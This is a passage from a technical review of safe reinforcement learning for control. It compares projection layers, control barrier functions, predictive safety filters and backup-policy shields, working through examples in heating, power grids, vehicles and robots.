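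A slow heating system needs a much longer planning horizon. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. Its MPC plans 24 hours ahead in 96 steps, eight times as many as PROF. The MPC computes the plan from scratch instead of projecting a network's proposal.

The house has no cooling and can start outside its comfort limits, so a strictly hard limit would sometimes be impossible to meet. The study therefore uses a penalty large enough to give the same plan as a hard limit whenever the limits can be met. Compared with the largest ordinary penalty tested, this hard version increased energy use and reduced discomfort. The choice between hard and soft limits changed energy use by 7% to 33%, while the choice among three algorithms changed it by at most 2% at the largest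 ordinary penalty. The reinforcement learners limit only average discomfort, so their "hard" limit is weaker than MPC's. The study also gave MPC exact weather forecasts, which a real house would not have.

Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon, and PROF does not account for them in the building study. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) also uses a network that outputs a complete sequence of future actions, but it accounts for these errors by tightening the limits by a separate amount for each future step. It sets these amounts using *conformal prediction*, which calculates margins from the errors a model made on data held back from training.

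In the worked example, suppose that 95% of such errors three steps ahead were below 0.4 degrees. The controller would then aim for 12.4 degrees instead of 12, and the smallest acceptable first action would rise from 2.31 to 2.94. A margin of 0.45 would leave no acceptable plan, since full heating reaches only 12.44. A margin makes it likely, but not certain, that the temperature will stay within the limit, provided that future errors resemble the earlier ones.

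Some limits over a horizon need no model of the building. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, consider a grid operator who asks a building to limit its energy use over a period of several hours. This is a limit on the sum of the actions,

$$\sum_{t} f(u_t) \le V ,$$

where $f(u_t)$ is the energy used in step $t$ and $V$ the budget. The controller only has to keep track of what is left. For example, if the budget is 12 kWh for four hours and the heating uses 6 kWh in the first hour, an average of 2 kWh per hour remains. Their safety filter recalculates this average at every step and adjusts the network's action accordingly, with a tolerance that depends on the room temperature and the electricity price.

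Using the average alone would be stricter than the budget requires. At the start of the period, it would allow only 3 kWh in the first hour, while a projection of the whole plan would allow 6 as long as later actions used less. The tolerance allows some of this flexibility. In simulation, the filter met every request and saved up to 50% compared with a rule-based controller, but the learned controller had slightly more temperature violations with the filter than without it. The filter considers room temperature but guarantees only the energy budget. Jüni and colleagues point to two filters from 2024 and 2025 that do plan ahead with MPC, but these need a model of the building.

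In a household task with a battery and a heat pump, Markgraf and colleagues require the indoor temperature to stay between 18 °C and 24 °C and the battery to stay within its capacity. The network receives forecasts of weather, solar power, demand and prices for the next five steps, but these forecasts are not part of the constraint. The safety check only considers which states the system could reach in the next step.

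*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports mixed results on this task. The score is mainly the negative of the electricity cost, so values closer to zero are better. With PPO, projection changed the average score from −2,739 to −2,293, a difference well within the uncertainty. These averages exclude failed runs, two of ten without projection and three of ten with it. With the soft actor-critic algorithm, projection made the score far worse, from −5,225 to −150,179. Both algorithms treated the projection as part of the environment. In a separate timing test on a pendulum, projection made training four to five times slower.

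### Power grids in 2025 and 2026

PROF's linearised grid model keeps the projection convex but wastes some solar power. Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, keep the nonlinear equations and replace the nearest safe action with one that is easier to find. Their method starts from an *interior point* $u_0$, which is a setting of the solar systems known to be safe, and moves along the straight line towards the raw action $\hat u$:

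$$u = u_0 + \kappa(\hat u - u_0), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1 .$$

If the raw action breaks a limit, the method tests the point halfway between it and the interior point. If that point is safe, the method next tries one closer to the raw action, and otherwise one closer to the interior point. Ten tests determine $\kappa$ to within about 0.001. The safe set is not convex, so the line may leave it and enter it again. The result is still safe, because the method returns only a point that has passed the test or the interior point itself.

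The guarantee therefore depends on the interior point, which Zhu and colleagues calculate from the current demand and sunlight using a linear formula. Before operation, they choose the formula's coefficients using a conservative convex approximation of the grid, so that the point is safe for every combination of demand and sunlight within a chosen range. The guarantee does not hold outside that range.

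On a test grid with 33 connection points, a network trained with penalties met the limits in 87.2% of cases. The correction raised this to 100% and took 3.2 milliseconds, compared with 89.4 milliseconds for finding the nearest safe action. The corrected actions had a cost 1.95% above the optimum, compared with 1.89% for the nearest safe actions. On a grid with 129 points, the correction took 7.1 milliseconds and finding the nearest safe action took 158.8. These networks learned by imitating an optimiser's solutions, not by reinforcement learning, and were trained without accounting for the correction. Each decision covers a single moment, as in PROF's grid study.

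Chen and colleagues regard computing time as a key limitation of PROF, and one of them, Donti, has since worked on a faster substitute for projection. In *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, Chzhen and Donti (2026) train one network to map actions into an abstract space where the safe ones should fill a ball, and a second network to map them back. To correct an action, they map it into this space, move it into the ball if it lies outside, and map the result back.

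This correction takes well under a millisecond but does not guarantee safety, because either translation can be wrong. On a test problem whose safe set consists of two separate crescents, the basic version met the constraint in 84% to 97% of cases, and a version with two return networks met it in every case. In a simulated navigation task, PPO with this correction had 24 violations per run, compared with 54 for the safer of two Lagrangian methods. However, its average reward was −1.1, compared with 2.2 for that Lagrangian method. Chzhen and Donti recommend the correction where speed matters more than strict safety. They have not tested it on energy systems, and their safe set in the navigation task covers only immediate violations.

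Other recent grid controllers also correct one decision at a time. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), several learning agents share a local grid, and a safety layer changes any actions that would break the voltage limits. In simulation, the agents learned faster and reached better policies than with penalties alone. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses a neural network for the same kind of voltage problem and repeatedly updates the solar inverters from new measurements.

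*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) controls a grid by switching its connections, so the actions form a finite list, and an unsafe action may have no nearest safe alternative. The controller simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any power line would exceed 98% of its capacity, the controller rejects the action and does nothing in that step. Unlike a projection, this replacement is the same whatever action was proposed, and it doesn't prepare the grid for a peak in demand several hours away.

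Electric car charging must keep voltage within limits at every moment, and each car should be ready when its owner leaves. *HetGPS* (2026) uses a projection to correct charging decisions that would break the voltage limits, but only after training. During training, the network learns about voltage through a cost. Readiness for departure also enters through costs, some of which apply while the car is still charging, and a separate rule adjusts the charging decisions in both training and use. PROF could in principle express the departure deadline as a linear inequality on the charging plan, because the energy in the battery is roughly the sum of what the charger has delivered.

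## Can an action that is safe now lead to a state with no safe action?

A car is 18 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. Its controller acts once a second and can take at most 4 m/s off the speed each time. With distance $d$, speed $v$ and braking $b$, a simple model is

$$d' = d - v, \qquad v' = v - b, \qquad 0 \le b \le \min(4, v).$$

Braking takes effect only in the following second, so the car will be 8 metres from the wall at the next step whatever the controller does. A projection that checks one step ahead therefore accepts every action, including not braking. But if the car doesn't brake, it will still be moving at 10 m/s when it is 8 metres from the wall, and no action can then prevent it from being 2 metres past the wall a second later. With full braking from the start, the car stops exactly at the wall, as its speed falls from 10 to 6, 2 and 0 m/s and its distance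 shrinks from 18 to 8, 2 and 0 metres.

### Why a longer horizon is not enough

Suppose the controller checks two steps ahead. The distance to the wall after two steps is $b_0 - 2$, where $b_0$ is the current braking, so the check requires $b_0 \ge 2$. A controller that brakes by exactly 2 m/s is then 8 metres from the wall, moving at 8 m/s. One step later it is at the wall and still moving at 4 m/s or more, so the second projection problem is already infeasible.

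A three-step check forces full braking here, but it fails at higher speeds. For example, a car at 14 m/s needs four steps and 32 metres to stop. A designer who knows the car's top speed can choose a long enough horizon, but must first work out how long the car takes to recover from its worst state. For a complicated system, this can be as hard as the original problem.

The missing property is *recursive feasibility*: a safe action today guarantees that there will be one tomorrow. If $U(x)$ is the safe action set in state $x$ and $f$ the model, the condition is

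$$u \in U(x) \;\Rightarrow\; U(f(x,u)) \ne \varnothing .$$

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, project onto the set of actions after which the system can remain safe at all future times. If the model is right and the first state has such an action, every later state will have one too. They warn that this set can be complicated, non-convex and prohibitively difficult to compute. The methods below each find a usable part of it.

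### Projecting into an invariant set

For the car, the calculation is easy. From speed $v$ it needs a stopping distance of

$$D(v) = v + \max(v-4,0) + \max(v-8,0) + \cdots$$

The states with $d \ge D(v)$ form the largest forward-invariant set in front of the wall, since the car crashes from every other state. The projection only has to keep the next state in this set:

$$\min_b\; (b-\hat b)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(v-b) \le d-v, \quad 0 \le b \le \min(4,v),$$

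where $\hat b$ is the raw action. At 10 m/s, full braking is the only safe action from 18 metres. From 20 metres the car must brake by at least 3 m/s, and from 28 metres it need not brake yet. The controller looks one step ahead, but the set already accounts for all later steps.

A *robust control invariant set* stays forward invariant under every disturbance in an assumed range. If the car may travel up to half a metre further than predicted in each second it moves, it needs 19.5 metres instead of 18 to stop from 10 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues use such sets in their experiments. When the model is linear and the set has flat faces, each face gives one linear inequality in the action, and the projection is a quadratic program.

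Finding the set is the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the largest such set for a nonlinear system, but it solves an equation over a grid of states. With 100 grid values per variable, three variables require a million points and ten require $10^{20}$. Sum-of-squares optimisation instead searches for a set described by a polynomial. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, this method also scales poorly and often finds a set much smaller than the largest one.

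### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $B(x)$ describes an invariant set by a margin that is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. In continuous time, the controller may choose any action that satisfies

$$\nabla B(x)^\top \dot x \ge -\alpha B(x), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

A Lyapunov function must decrease in every state, whereas this condition only limits how fast the margin $B(x)$ can shrink. The limit tightens as the margin shrinks, so $B(x(t)) \ge e^{-\alpha t}B(x(0))$ and the system never crosses the boundary of the safe set. Many mechanical systems have the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, which makes the condition a single linear inequality in the action $u$.

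Consider the car again, now with continuous braking $u$ of up to 4 m/s². The obvious margin is the distance to the wall, but its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't depend on the braking at all. A usable margin subtracts the stopping distance:

$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{8}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u \ge 4\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha B}{v}\Big).$$

At 18 metres and 10 m/s, $B$ is 5.5. The car must brake at 1.8 m/s² or more with $\alpha = 1$ per second, and at 2.9 m/s² or more with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second. A smaller $\alpha$ makes it brake earlier. While $B$ is positive, the required braking never exceeds 4 m/s², so the projection always has a solution.

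Pham and colleagues' collision rule for robot arms has the same form, but its margin is only the distance and doesn't include how hard the motors can brake, so the rule can conflict with the torque limits. A valid barrier function has to include the limits on the actions, and Ganai and colleagues note that no systematic way exists to find one for a general nonlinear system. They also say the resulting safe sets are too cautious.

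### Plans that end somewhere safe

A controller can avoid computing a large invariant set in advance by planning its way into a small one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call their version a *predictive safety filter*. At every step it solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\; & \lVert u_0 - \hat u\rVert \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S_N ,
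\end{aligned}
$$

where $X$ and $U$ contain the allowed states and actions and $S_N$ is a *terminal safe set*, in which a known controller can take over. The controller carries out $u_0$ and then solves the problem again.

If the terminal set is forward invariant, the filter is recursively feasible. After the controller applies $u_0$, the rest of the plan still leads into the terminal set. Adding one action that keeps the system there gives a valid plan of the original length, so the next problem also has a solution.

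For the car, the terminal set could be all states in which it is standing still in front of the wall. With a three-step horizon, the filter then finds the full-braking plan from 18 metres. With a two-step horizon, it finds no plan even from 100 metres, because the car can't stop from 10 m/s in two steps. A short horizon therefore makes the filter too permissive without a terminal set and too restrictive with one. The designer can compensate for the restriction with a longer horizon or a larger terminal set.

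Wabersich and Zeilinger don't require an invariant terminal set. Their known controller has to keep the system within its limits, but the system may still leave the terminal set, and then a new plan may not exist. If there is none, the filter shortens the horizon at each step so that it can follow the rest of its last valid plan, and the known controller takes over at the end. Their full method also uses a model learned from data and guarantees safety with a chosen probability. It tightens the limits along the plan because the range of possible states grows with each step. They demonstrate it on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright without overshooting. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a way to recover if the filter's problem becomes infeasible.

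The filter measures only the change to the first action, while PROF measures the distance between whole plans. In the room-heating example, PROF changed a first action of 0 to 2.37, while the filter would choose 2.31, the smallest value that meets the deadline. PROF also has no terminal set to make it recursively feasible.

Gros and colleagues extend the projection of one action to a robust model predictive control problem. It chooses the first action $u_0$ together with a backup policy $\pi^S$ for all later steps:

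$$\min_{u_0,\,\pi^S}\; \tfrac12\lVert u_0 - \hat u\rVert^2 + \varphi(\pi^S,\pi_\theta).$$

The limits must hold for $u_0$ and for every state the real system could reach under $\pi^S$ at any later time. Because $\pi^S$ is a policy and not a fixed list of actions, it can correct for disturbances as they occur. The term $\varphi$ lets the designer express a preference about the rest of the plan, such as a low cost, so the first action may differ from the nearest safe one. Gros and colleagues show that their gradient formulas for a simple projection also apply to this problem, but in the stochastic case they apply only if $\varphi$ doesn't depend on the network's weights.

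Their example has a two-dimensional state that must stay within a circle of radius 1. The state rotates by 20° at every step, with random noise of up to 0.1, while the controller's model rotates it by 25° and enlarges it by 10%. The controller plans ten steps ahead and surrounds each predicted state with a ball that accounts for the noise but not for the error in the model, which can reach about 0.14 per step at the edge of the circle. The example therefore illustrates the optimisation problem but does not guarantee that the actual state stays within the circle.

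### Certifying an action by simulating a backup

Optimising a whole plan at every step can take too long. A faster approach is to fix a *backup policy* in advance, such as "brake as hard as possible", and simulate it. An action is safe if the backup policy could still bring the system into a small invariant set afterwards without breaking a limit on the way. The states from which the backup policy succeeds also form an invariant set, and the method doesn't need an explicit description of it.

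The worse the backup policy, the more cautious the controller has to be. With full braking as the backup, the car in the one-second model is safe at 10 m/s when it is 18 metres from the wall. If the backup reduces the speed by only 2 m/s per step, the car needs $10+8+6+4+2 = 30$ metres, so the controller has to intervene much earlier.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three ways to use the simulation. The *backup control barrier function* turns it into a projection. Let $m_\tau(x)$ be the margin to the limit at a future moment $\tau$ of the simulated run. The controller calculates how its present action would change this margin and requires

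$$\dot m_\tau(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, m_\tau(x)$$

for moments throughout the run, with a similar condition for reaching the small invariant set at the end. For systems of the form $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u$, each condition is linear in the action. The backup action always satisfies them, because it leaves the simulated run as it was and so doesn't reduce any margin. In the continuous car example, the smallest margin in a simulated full stop is $d - v^2/8$, so the simulation produces the barrier function that the designer would otherwise have to derive.

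*Model predictive shielding* simulates one step with the raw action followed by the backup policy, instead of projecting the action. If the simulated trajectory is safe, the controller carries out the raw action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup action. In the one-second model, suppose a car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and the raw action is not to brake. The car would brake by 4 m/s under shielding and by 3 m/s under projection.

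The third method, *gatekeeper*, also switches between the two policies, but it searches for the longest time the original policy can continue before the backup must take over. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the original policy in every state where shielding does. It can also accept the original policy in states where switching to the backup immediately would fail but switching later would work.

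In the first driving task, a robot has to get through a corridor while a faster obstacle as wide as the corridor passes repeatedly, and its backup policy is to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drives on a five-lane road, and its backup policy is to change to an empty lane. For each filter, the table gives the share of time it left the original policy unchanged and its computing time per decision, both averaged over five trials.

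| Filter | Corridor: unchanged; time | Road: unchanged; time |
|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8%; 10.3 ms | 60.8%; 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3%; 1.3 ms | 67.5%; 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5%; 10.9 ms | 100%; 3.6 ms |

Only gatekeeper got the robot through the corridor. With the other filters, the robot kept returning to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Testing all the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the corridor to 1.3 ms. Gatekeeper's advantage depends on predicting what the original policy and the obstacle will do up to ten seconds ahead in the corridor and six on the road. Kim and colleagues point out that with a short search horizon, gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding.

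### Learning a better backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* addresses the weakness of hand-designed backup policies. Its method, PS2-RL, first trains a network to recover from as many states as possible. It then trains a second network to do the task, with the backup control barrier function as a projection layer.

The designer begins with an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering in place, and a linear controller that stabilises it. The *base set* is a small ellipsoid around the equilibrium. The designer uses a Lyapunov function to prove that the linear controller keeps the system inside this set without exceeding the limits on states or actions. This is the only set the designer has to certify in advance.

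In phase I, reinforcement learning trains a *safe-arrival policy* to bring the system into the base set. A run that arrives after $N$ steps without breaking a limit has value $\beta^N$, where $\beta$ is a discount factor below 1, and every other run has value zero. The best policy therefore recovers from every state where recovery is possible, and does so as fast as it can. Speed matters because the simulation in phase II covers only a fixed length of time.

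The safe-arrival policy needs no safety proof of its own because the controller simulates it from the current state at every step. A badly trained network therefore shrinks the certified set but doesn't make the system unsafe inside that set.

Phase II freezes this backup policy and trains the task network through a *control-invariant layer*. The layer simulates the backup policy and derives one linear inequality for each limit at each simulated moment. It then adds the limits on the actions and solves a quadratic program for the nearest safe action. The theorem guarantees that a system that starts in the certified set stays within its limits, whatever the task network's weights.

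The theorem requires an exact, deterministic model of the form $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u$, or a guarantee that the real system behaves like it. The controller must also update fast enough, because the layer checks the simulated run only at discrete times and holds each action until the next update.

In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle has to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre while following a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side. Even if it drove exactly along the limit whenever the path was outside it, its average error would be about 0.35 metres. In the second, a drone with ten state variables flies a vertical loop, flipping over completely, under a ceiling half a metre lower than the top of the loop. Each method was used to train ten policies, and each policy was tested in 1,000 runs. The table gives the typical position error (sideways only for the lane experiment)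 and the share of runs without a violation.

| Method | Lane | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 0.53 m; 1.8% | 1.00 m; 47.3% |
| High penalty | 1.11 m; 100% | 1.14 m; 99.9% |
| Lagrangian method | 0.52 m; 30.0% | 1.94 m; 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m; 64.2% | 10.62 m; 70.0% |
| Barrier function | 1.75 m; 100% | 3.71 m; 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m; 97.8% | 1.99 m; 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m; 100% | 1.34 m; 100% |
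| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m; 100% | 0.59 m; 100% |

The last two rows differ only in the backup policy, so comparing them isolates the benefit of phase I. In the lane task, the learned policy could recover from 33% of the tested states, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one. For the drone, the shares were 84% and 60% overall, and 69.3% and 35.5% for states just below the ceiling. The drone states came from around the planned loop, so these figures are little evidence about recovery elsewhere.

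In the drone task, the barrier-function baseline's condition could restrict the thrust but not the rotation, although a drone needs both to stay below a ceiling. PS2-RL simulates how thrust and rotation together affect the later height, so its layer can use both.

Training through the layer doesn't make the task network safe without it. When the experimenters removed the layer from one trained drone policy, the drone flew above the ceiling in all 1,000 runs, by half a metre on average. Adding the layer to the unconstrained policy from which training had started kept the drone safe in every run, but training through the layer then reduced the position error by 45%.

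The vehicle has only three state variables, so Hamilton–Jacobi reachability could compute its largest invariant set for comparison. With a backup horizon of three seconds instead of one, a newly trained safe-arrival policy covered 98.2% of that set at a speed of 5 m/s. This comparison isn't possible for the drone, so it is unknown how much of the drone's largest invariant set the method misses.

On one graphics processor, phase I took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the drone, and phase II took 4.4 hours for the vehicle and 12.8 hours for the drone. Choosing an action took 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle and 0.62 milliseconds for the drone. Adding two walls increased the number of inequalities for the drone from 110 to 312, but the time per action rose only to 0.82 milliseconds, and all runs remained safe. Computation grows in proportion to the number of inequalities and with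 the cube of the number of state variables, which is far slower than the exponential growth of a grid. However, ten variables is a modest number for a robot, and the method has so far run only in simulation.

### Choosing between the methods

Invariant sets and barrier functions require most of the work before the controller runs, and each projection then takes little computation. Predictive filters and backup policies move much of that work into every control step, so they can handle systems for which nobody can compute a large invariant set.

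| Method | What the designer supplies | What makes it cautious | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust control invariant set | A model, a disturbance bound and the set | A set smaller than the largest one | Cheap to use; grid methods grow exponentially with the number of states |
| Control barrier function | A model and a valid function | A small set or a low $\alpha$ | Often one linear inequality; the function is hard to find |
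| Predictive safety filter | A model, a terminal set and a controller for it | A short horizon or a small terminal set | Solves a planning problem at every step |
| Backup control barrier function | A model, a base set and a backup policy | A weak backup policy or a short simulation | One inequality per limit and simulated moment |
| Model predictive shielding | The same | The same, and it switches fully to the backup | One simulation per step |
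| gatekeeper | The same, plus a prediction of the original policy | A short or coarse search | Several simulations, which can run in parallel |
| PS2-RL | A differentiable model and a base set | States from which the learned backup fails | Two training phases, then a quadratic program per step |

A designer can also avoid projection by offering the learner only safe actions. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) builds a finite list of actions that all keep the system in the same invariant set. For a hovering quadcopter, each action selects one of several stabilising linear controllers. The learner can then explore freely, but only within the behaviour that these controllers allow.

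## What happens when the model is wrong or no safe action exists?

A projection enforces a constraint exactly as the designer wrote it. If the constraint concerns future states, enforcing it relies on a model, forecasts and sensor readings, and errors in any of these can make the real system unsafe. Looking further ahead doesn't remove this dependence, because a proof that each safe state leads to another safe state applies only to the modelled system.

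### How a model error uses up a safety margin

Suppose a robot is $h$ metres from a wall and moves $u$ metres towards it in each step. The model predicts that the next distance will be $h' = h - u$, and a barrier condition lets the distance shrink by at most half per step, which gives $u \le 0.5h$. The real robot, however, slides up to 10 cm further than the model predicts. If it starts 1 metre away, always moves as far as the condition allows and slides the full 10 cm each time, it is 40 cm from the wall after one step and 10 cm after two, and it hits the wall in the third even though every action satisfied the constraint.

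The designer can tighten the constraint by the error bound and require a predicted distance of at least $0.5h + 0.1$. The robot may then move only $0.5h - 0.1$ metres. Even if it slides the full 10 cm, the distance at most halves, so it never reaches the wall. But if it doesn't slide at all, it can't get closer than 20 cm, so it can't reach an object 10 cm from the wall.

Tightening can also leave no safe action, as it did in the room-heating example with a margin of 0.45 degrees.

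Chen and colleagues tightened their grid's voltage limits in this way, and Donti and colleagues' stability condition accounts for the worst disturbance within a bound. Each guarantee holds only if its bound is correct.

### Finding an error bound

A model's errors depend on which policy is running, so a bound based on errors measured under one policy may not hold under another. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) study filters whose models come from data. They set each margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on held-out data from the data-collection policy. On some policies trained later for simulated quadrotors, the same margins covered only 3% of the errors.

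The policy that collected the original data added very little random variation to its actions, so the state almost entirely determined each action and the fitted model couldn't separate the effects of state and action. For one quadrotor, the model got the direction of a motor's effect wrong, although its predictions were accurate for actions like those in the data. Adding much more random variation during data collection raised typical coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%. Recalculating the margins without improving the model made them 5 to 13 times larger, which left the motors too little power to meet the altitude constraints reliably.

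Even a well-fitted model describes only the system that produced its training data. A simulated quadrotor 5% heavier than expected broke its altitude limit in every episode of both three-dimensional tasks. Replacing the learned model with accurate equations for the original weight did not help. The thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight took up half of that margin.

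Kushwaha and Biron therefore also test the complete controller. They fix a list of margins in advance and run 300 new episodes with each, from the largest margin down, until a margin fails. A margin passes if at most 8 of its 300 episodes are unsafe, which gives 95% confidence that the risk per episode is at most 5%. The test needs no assumption about the model, but its result applies only to that policy under the tested conditions and still allows some unsafe episodes. Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed. For a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, the margins that passed reduced the average reward from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly.

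### Loosening the constraint

When no action satisfies every constraint, the controller still has to do something. Many filters add a *slack variable* $\xi \ge 0$, which loosens the constraint at a price. For one constraint $a^\top u \ge b$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{u,\,\xi \ge 0}\; \lVert u - \hat u\rVert^2 + p(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top u + \xi \ge b .$$

The form of $p$ matters, as it does with the penalties for a cold office. A squared penalty leaves some violation even when the filter could satisfy the constraint. *Power System CBFs* (2026) also describes this effect for power grids. Kushwaha and Biron prove that with a linear penalty, the filter uses slack only when it can't satisfy the constraint without it, provided the penalty's weight exceeds the largest multiplier of the original problem.

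The safety guarantee covers only steps with zero slack. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's navigation tasks, a robot has to turn before it can push itself away from a wall, but the filter checks only one step ahead. It used slack in 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe. Larger margins didn't help, because the filter used more slack to satisfy them.

### Switching to a backup

A backup controller can preserve the safety guarantee if the designer has proved that it works from the current state. *FastBridge* (2026), a paper on fast quadrotor flight, allows the policy behind a backup control barrier function to take over whenever the projection is infeasible, provided that the policy's actions also vary smoothly with the state. But if a model error has carried the system out of the region where the backup succeeds, the backup no longer guarantees safety either.

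Many fallbacks have no such proof. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tried two on a simulated humanoid robot. One makes the joints resist their own motion, and the other executes the raw action subject only to the torque limits. On uneven ground, the robot typically lasted 10 to 11 seconds with either fallback, about as long as without the filter. The researchers acknowledge that both give up the formal guarantee.

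### Choosing the least harmful action

If a violation is unavoidable, the controller can still try to make it as small as possible. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a critic $Q_h(x,u)$ to estimate the worst future harm if the controller takes action $u$ and then acts as safely as possible. For a humanoid near a person, harm is the depth to which any part of the robot enters a protected area. A value of zero or less means that the robot can stay out. A second network then learns to correct raw actions by minimising

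$$\lVert u - \hat u\rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\, Q_h(x,u) + \delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. While safe actions exist, a large $\lambda$ makes the result approximate a projection. When none exists, the same formula favours the action with the least predicted harm. The exact minimiser's predicted harm exceeds the lowest possible value by at most $D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two allowed actions. For $D = 2$ and $\lambda = 100$, that is 0.04.

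One test of the method used an object with limited braking that had to stay between two boundaries. When the object started in a state where it could not stop in time, the method's average overshoot matched that of the mathematically optimal controller. A policy trained with a heavy penalty did equally well in these states.

In a harder test, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints received a push near a protected area. With the new method, it stayed out in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier-function filter and 21.5% without a filter. In episodes where every method failed, the deepest intrusion averaged 0.153 with the new method, 0.165 to 0.175 with the barrier filters and 0.253 without a filter. The advantage over the barrier filters is small, and results varied widely between episodes. The robot had learned to fall away from the protected area when it couldn't keep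 its balance, which lowered its average return from 123 to 80.

The critic and the correction network both make errors, so Zhang, Singh and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee. The bound also applies to the harm the critic predicts, not the harm that occurs.

### Slack that grows with uncertainty

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes a safety layer for a four-legged robot that corrects actions less when the five copies of its critic disagree. Each of the critic's training examples records whether the robot fell within the next $H$ steps, and later falls count for less, by a factor of 0.95 per step. Because falls become rare as the policy improves, the method stores them separately and draws 80% of its training examples from that store.

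The method estimates the probability of staying upright by averaging the lowest 40% of the copies' estimates. A barrier condition then limits how fast this probability may drop. With the listed settings, the probability can fall at most halfway towards 0.5 in one step, for example from 0.9 to 0.7.

The smaller correction comes from a slack variable in the linearised condition, $a^\top u + \sigma\xi \ge c$, with a penalty of $\lambda_s\xi^2$. Here $a$ measures how strongly the action affects the estimate, and $\sigma$ is the disagreement between the copies. The correction makes up only a fraction

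$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}$$

of the shortfall. With the listed weight $\lambda_s = 1{,}000$ and a disagreement of $\sigma = 0.3$, this is 99% if $\lVert a\rVert = 0.1$, but only 53% if $\lVert a\rVert = 0.01$. The slack therefore matters mainly where the action barely affects the estimate. There, making up a shortfall of 0.1 would take a correction of length 10, and the slack reduces this to about 5.

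Ju, Peters and Arenz, who developed the method, also examined what happens when the model is wrong. One version of their critic uses a simulator to predict the next state, then estimates how safe that state is. In a test on uneven ground with strong pushes, this version's estimate dropped to about 0.5 when the robot was almost certain to stay upright, which triggered needless corrections. An estimate that is too high could hide a real danger. The version used in the main experiments takes the action as an input and learns its effect from experience. It handled pushes better, but the simulator version did better when the actions were very noisy.

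The paper compares its critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor from 2025. On flat ground, the new critic gave warning an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a fall, compared with 12 steps for SafeFall. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground, while SafeFall missed 17% and 25%. However, it raised false alarms in 6% to 7% of safe episodes, compared with 1% to 2% for SafeFall. The paper also reports overall accuracies of 62% and 58% for the new critic, which are too low to be consistent with these error rates. In addition, the text recommends a horizon of 25 steps, but the list of settings gives 5.

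All the tests took place in simulation, and a filter whose critic misses falls can't guarantee that the robot stays upright.

### Keeping a car within its grip

A car's safe steering angles depend on how much grip its tyres have left, and each steering command changes that grip. In *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a network proposes ten pairs of front and rear steering angles, and the safety layer projects them one pair at a time. After each projection, the layer predicts how the car will respond and updates the constraints for the next pair.

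The gradient can pass back through the whole chain of projections, so a correction late in the plan can influence how the network steers earlier. But unlike PROF's projection, each projection accounts for only its own step, so the network has to learn to act early to meet a later limit.

The limits on steering angle and steering speed are strict. The other constraints have slack, including one for each tyre:

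$$\Big(\frac{F_x}{\mu F_z}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{F_y}{\mu F_z}\Big)^2 \le 1 - \rho .$$

Here $F_x$ is the braking or driving force, $F_y$ the cornering force, $\mu F_z$ the tyre's total grip and $\rho$ a reserve. With $\rho = 0.15$, a tyre that uses 60% of its grip for braking may use 70% for cornering, instead of the 80% allowed without a reserve. If braking uses 95% of the grip, no cornering force satisfies the constraint. The software then substitutes an allowance of 1% so that it can continue, but this does not give the tyre any more grip.

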